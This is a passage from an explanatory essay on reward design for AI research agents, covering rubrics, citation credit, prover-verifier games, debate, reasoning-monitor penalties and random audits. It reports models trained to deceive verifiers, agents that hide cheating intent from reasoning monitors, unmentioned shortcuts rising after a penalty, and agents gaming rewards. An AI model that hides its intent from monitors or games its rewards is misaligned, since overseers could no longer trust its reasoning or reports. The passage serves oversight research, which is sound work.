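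Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, changed the order in which the criteria and the question are written. Most systems start with a question and ask a model what a good answer should contain. DeepRubric starts with a broad topic, splits it repeatedly into narrower questions, and keeps only those for which it finds documents. A model then writes both the research question and the rubric from the resulting tree of evidence. For a topic such as free buses, branches could cover cost, ridership and traffic, with a document behind each factual criterion. The overall reward is

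0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

With these weights, if the citation part worked exactly as in DR Tulu, the trivial report's advantage would shrink from 0.12 to 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024. The report on contested evidence would then overtake it with a rubric score five percentage points higher. The weighting helps only if the rubric covers the contested evidence.

Zhu and colleagues tested the rubrics directly on 750 reports, pairing each with a copy in which they had changed three to five facts, such as names and dates. A rubric passed if the original scored higher. Rubrics built from evidence trees failed on 6% of the pairs, compared with 13% for rubrics that a model wrote from the question and a search. The trained agent matched DR Tulu's average on three tests (68.3 against 68.2) using about a thirteenth as much computation for reinforcement learning.

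The corruption test covers altered facts but not missing ones. DeepRubric's documents come from Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, so a rubric for the bus question would probably not mention anything that exists only in council papers. An agent could cover every criterion and still omit the evaluation that should decide the vote. The tree works like the candidate pools described earlier and has the same limitation.

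### Credit for connected evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to reward agents on questions that have one correct answer but take several steps to solve. Take the question "Which company supplied the buses to the town next to Northwick that abolished fares in 2022?" An agent might guess the company from a single news story, but it should establish that Eastmere borders Northwick, that Eastmere abolished fares in 2022, and that a particular company supplied its buses.

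The citation-aware rubric makes each of these steps a criterion. The agent must name the hidden town, cite a page that supports the step, and connect the step to the final answer. A well-sourced fact about some other town would earn no credit, because no chain links it to the company.

The agent gets credit for evidence only if the final answer is correct. In simplified form,

reward = correct × [(1 − a) + a × share of criteria met]

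where "correct" is 1 or 0 and a sets how much the evidence counts. With a at 0.3, a correct answer earns 1.0 with a complete chain, 0.8 with one criterion in three, and 0.7 with no evidence. A wrong answer earns nothing, however many citations it has. Without this condition, an agent could collect points for thorough-looking research that leads to the wrong company.

Agents trained with this reward did better on several search tests than agents rewarded for correctness alone. They also took fewer shortcuts, and the benefit carried over to open-ended research tasks. But the method needs training questions with known answers. Nobody can mark a report on whether to abolish bus fares, for example, simply correct or incorrect, so the developer has to train on other questions and hope that the habit of connecting evidence transfers.

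### Training for legibility

An argument is legible if someone less capable than its author can check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models for legibility with a game on school mathematics problems. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether they are correct. In some rounds the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In others it has a "sneaky" role and is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on these wrong solutions and becomes harder to fool.

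The game was introduced because rewarding only correct answers had made solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them. Training with the game made the helpful solutions easier for people to judge, even though the verifier used in training was only a small model. However, the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely to get the right answer. This gap might be smaller if one model solved the problem and another was trained to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check.

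Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to detect as training went on. The game therefore produces a skilled deceiver as well as a clear explainer, and a developer would have to make sure to release only the explainer.

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either, so that each model helps the judge check the other's claims. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. For the bus question, one model might cite the 21% rise in ridership, and the other would gain by pointing out the new routes.

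Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges.

Later tests suggest that debate helps mostly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate did better than having the judge answer directly on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the text. Results were mixed on mathematics, coding and other tasks where the judge saw everything. Debate is more likely to help readers who have not opened the sources, since the agent has read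 pages that they have not.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates. Judges became more accurate when they heard debates between the trained models, but showed no such improvement when a model had learned to persuade them without an opponent. This is close to the difference between a checkable report and a persuasive one, because skill in arguing helped the judge only when another model had an incentive to find the flaws.

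None of these experiments trained agents to write long reports from the open web. Two debaters with the same search tool could also overlook the same evaluation, and then neither would bring it up.

### Penalizing what the model writes about its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and penalizing bad intentions in that reasoning can teach them to hide those intentions. For example, a judge could reduce an agent's reward for writing "I haven't opened this page, but the title fits". Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of penalty on coding tasks in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The agent lost reward when a second model found bad intentions in its reasoning. When the penalty strongly influenced training, the agent learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. The researchers advise developers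 not to put strong optimization pressure on written reasoning.

Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after a training run accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in mentions therefore doesn't show that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

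The same danger applies to provenance records. If an agent loses reward whenever it records that it cited an unopened page, it can avoid the penalty either by opening the pages it cites or by no longer recording that it didn't open them. A developer should therefore base the penalty on the software's own log of what the agent did.

Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of an eight-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. On new questions, the classifier separated invented citations from real ones with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. A classifier trained on citations could help select which ones to check, but using it as a reward could teach the model to change its internal activity instead of its citations.

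### Further designs and how far anyone has tested them

Several other rewards could make up for what citation scores and rubrics miss.

| Design | How an agent could exploit it | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough audits of randomly chosen claims | Unsupported claims still pay if audits are rare or penalties small | Apparently not for research agents |
| Reward for disclosing gaps | Adding "more research is needed" to every report | As a prompt, but apparently not as a reward |
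| Reward for reporting counter-evidence | Presenting a weak objection as an even dispute | Apparently not as a separate reward |
| Separate scores for support and coverage | Making up for low coverage with trivial, well-sourced claims | Yes, when added together; apparently not when multiplied |

Random audits apply the logic of the inspection game to training. Suppose an unsupported but impressive claim raises a report's reward by 0.02, and that audits cover 5% of claims and catch 80% of the unsupported ones. The claim stops paying if the penalty exceeds

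0.02 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 0.5

If auditors check only 1% of claims, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5, which is more than the reward for a perfect report. Rare, heavy penalties also make learning slow and erratic, because most bad reports receive no penalty and a few receive a very large one.

Cost is the other limit. According to Zhu and colleagues, DR Tulu's main training run involved 486,400 attempts to answer questions and cost at least $30,000. Its answers had about 36 citations each in one test, so the run may have produced around 17 million cited claims. DeepFact-Eval, the thorough checking agent described earlier, cost $1.16 per claim. At that price, auditing just 1% of the claims would cost about $200,000, several times the cost of the training run. Thorough audits therefore make more sense late in training, or for measuring how often the everyday judge is wrong.

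Training has to score an admitted gap higher than an unsupported claim, or the agent will do better by guessing. If a supported claim scores 1 point and both an unsupported claim and an admitted gap score 0, the agent should always guess. If an unsupported claim loses 3 points instead, the agent should guess only when it is more than 75% sure, because at 75% the expected score is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for admitting the gap. Naboulsi found that even an instruction can change this behaviour. When the prompt stated that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

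Training should reward an agent for reporting a gap in its evidence only if the gap is specific and real. For example, a program can check the statement "The agent found an evaluation of car traffic in Eastmere but could not open it" against the agent's log. A general remark about limited evidence should receive no reward.

To train an agent to report counter-evidence, the developer needs questions for which the available evidence is already known. The developer could build a collection of documents on free buses in which one sound evaluation contradicts the others, and reward the agent for reporting that evaluation. In other collections, all the sound evidence would agree, and the agent would lose points for inventing a dispute. The reward should also depend on whether the agent states the balance of the evidence correctly.

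Judging support and judging coverage require different material, so it makes sense to use a separate judge for each. The support judge needs a claim and the full text of its source. The coverage judge needs the whole report and a list of what it should contain, and does better without the agent's account of how thorough it was.

How the developer combines the two scores can change which report ranks higher. Suppose a trivial report scores 100% for support and 30% for coverage, while a more ambitious one scores 80% and 45%. Averaging gives the trivial report 65% and the ambitious one 62.5%, while multiplying gives them 30% and 36%. When the scores are multiplied, an agent can't make up for a poor score on one measure with a perfect score on the other. The drawback is that a judge's mistake on either score affects the whole reward, so a developer would want to measure both judges' error rates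 before relying on the multiplied score.
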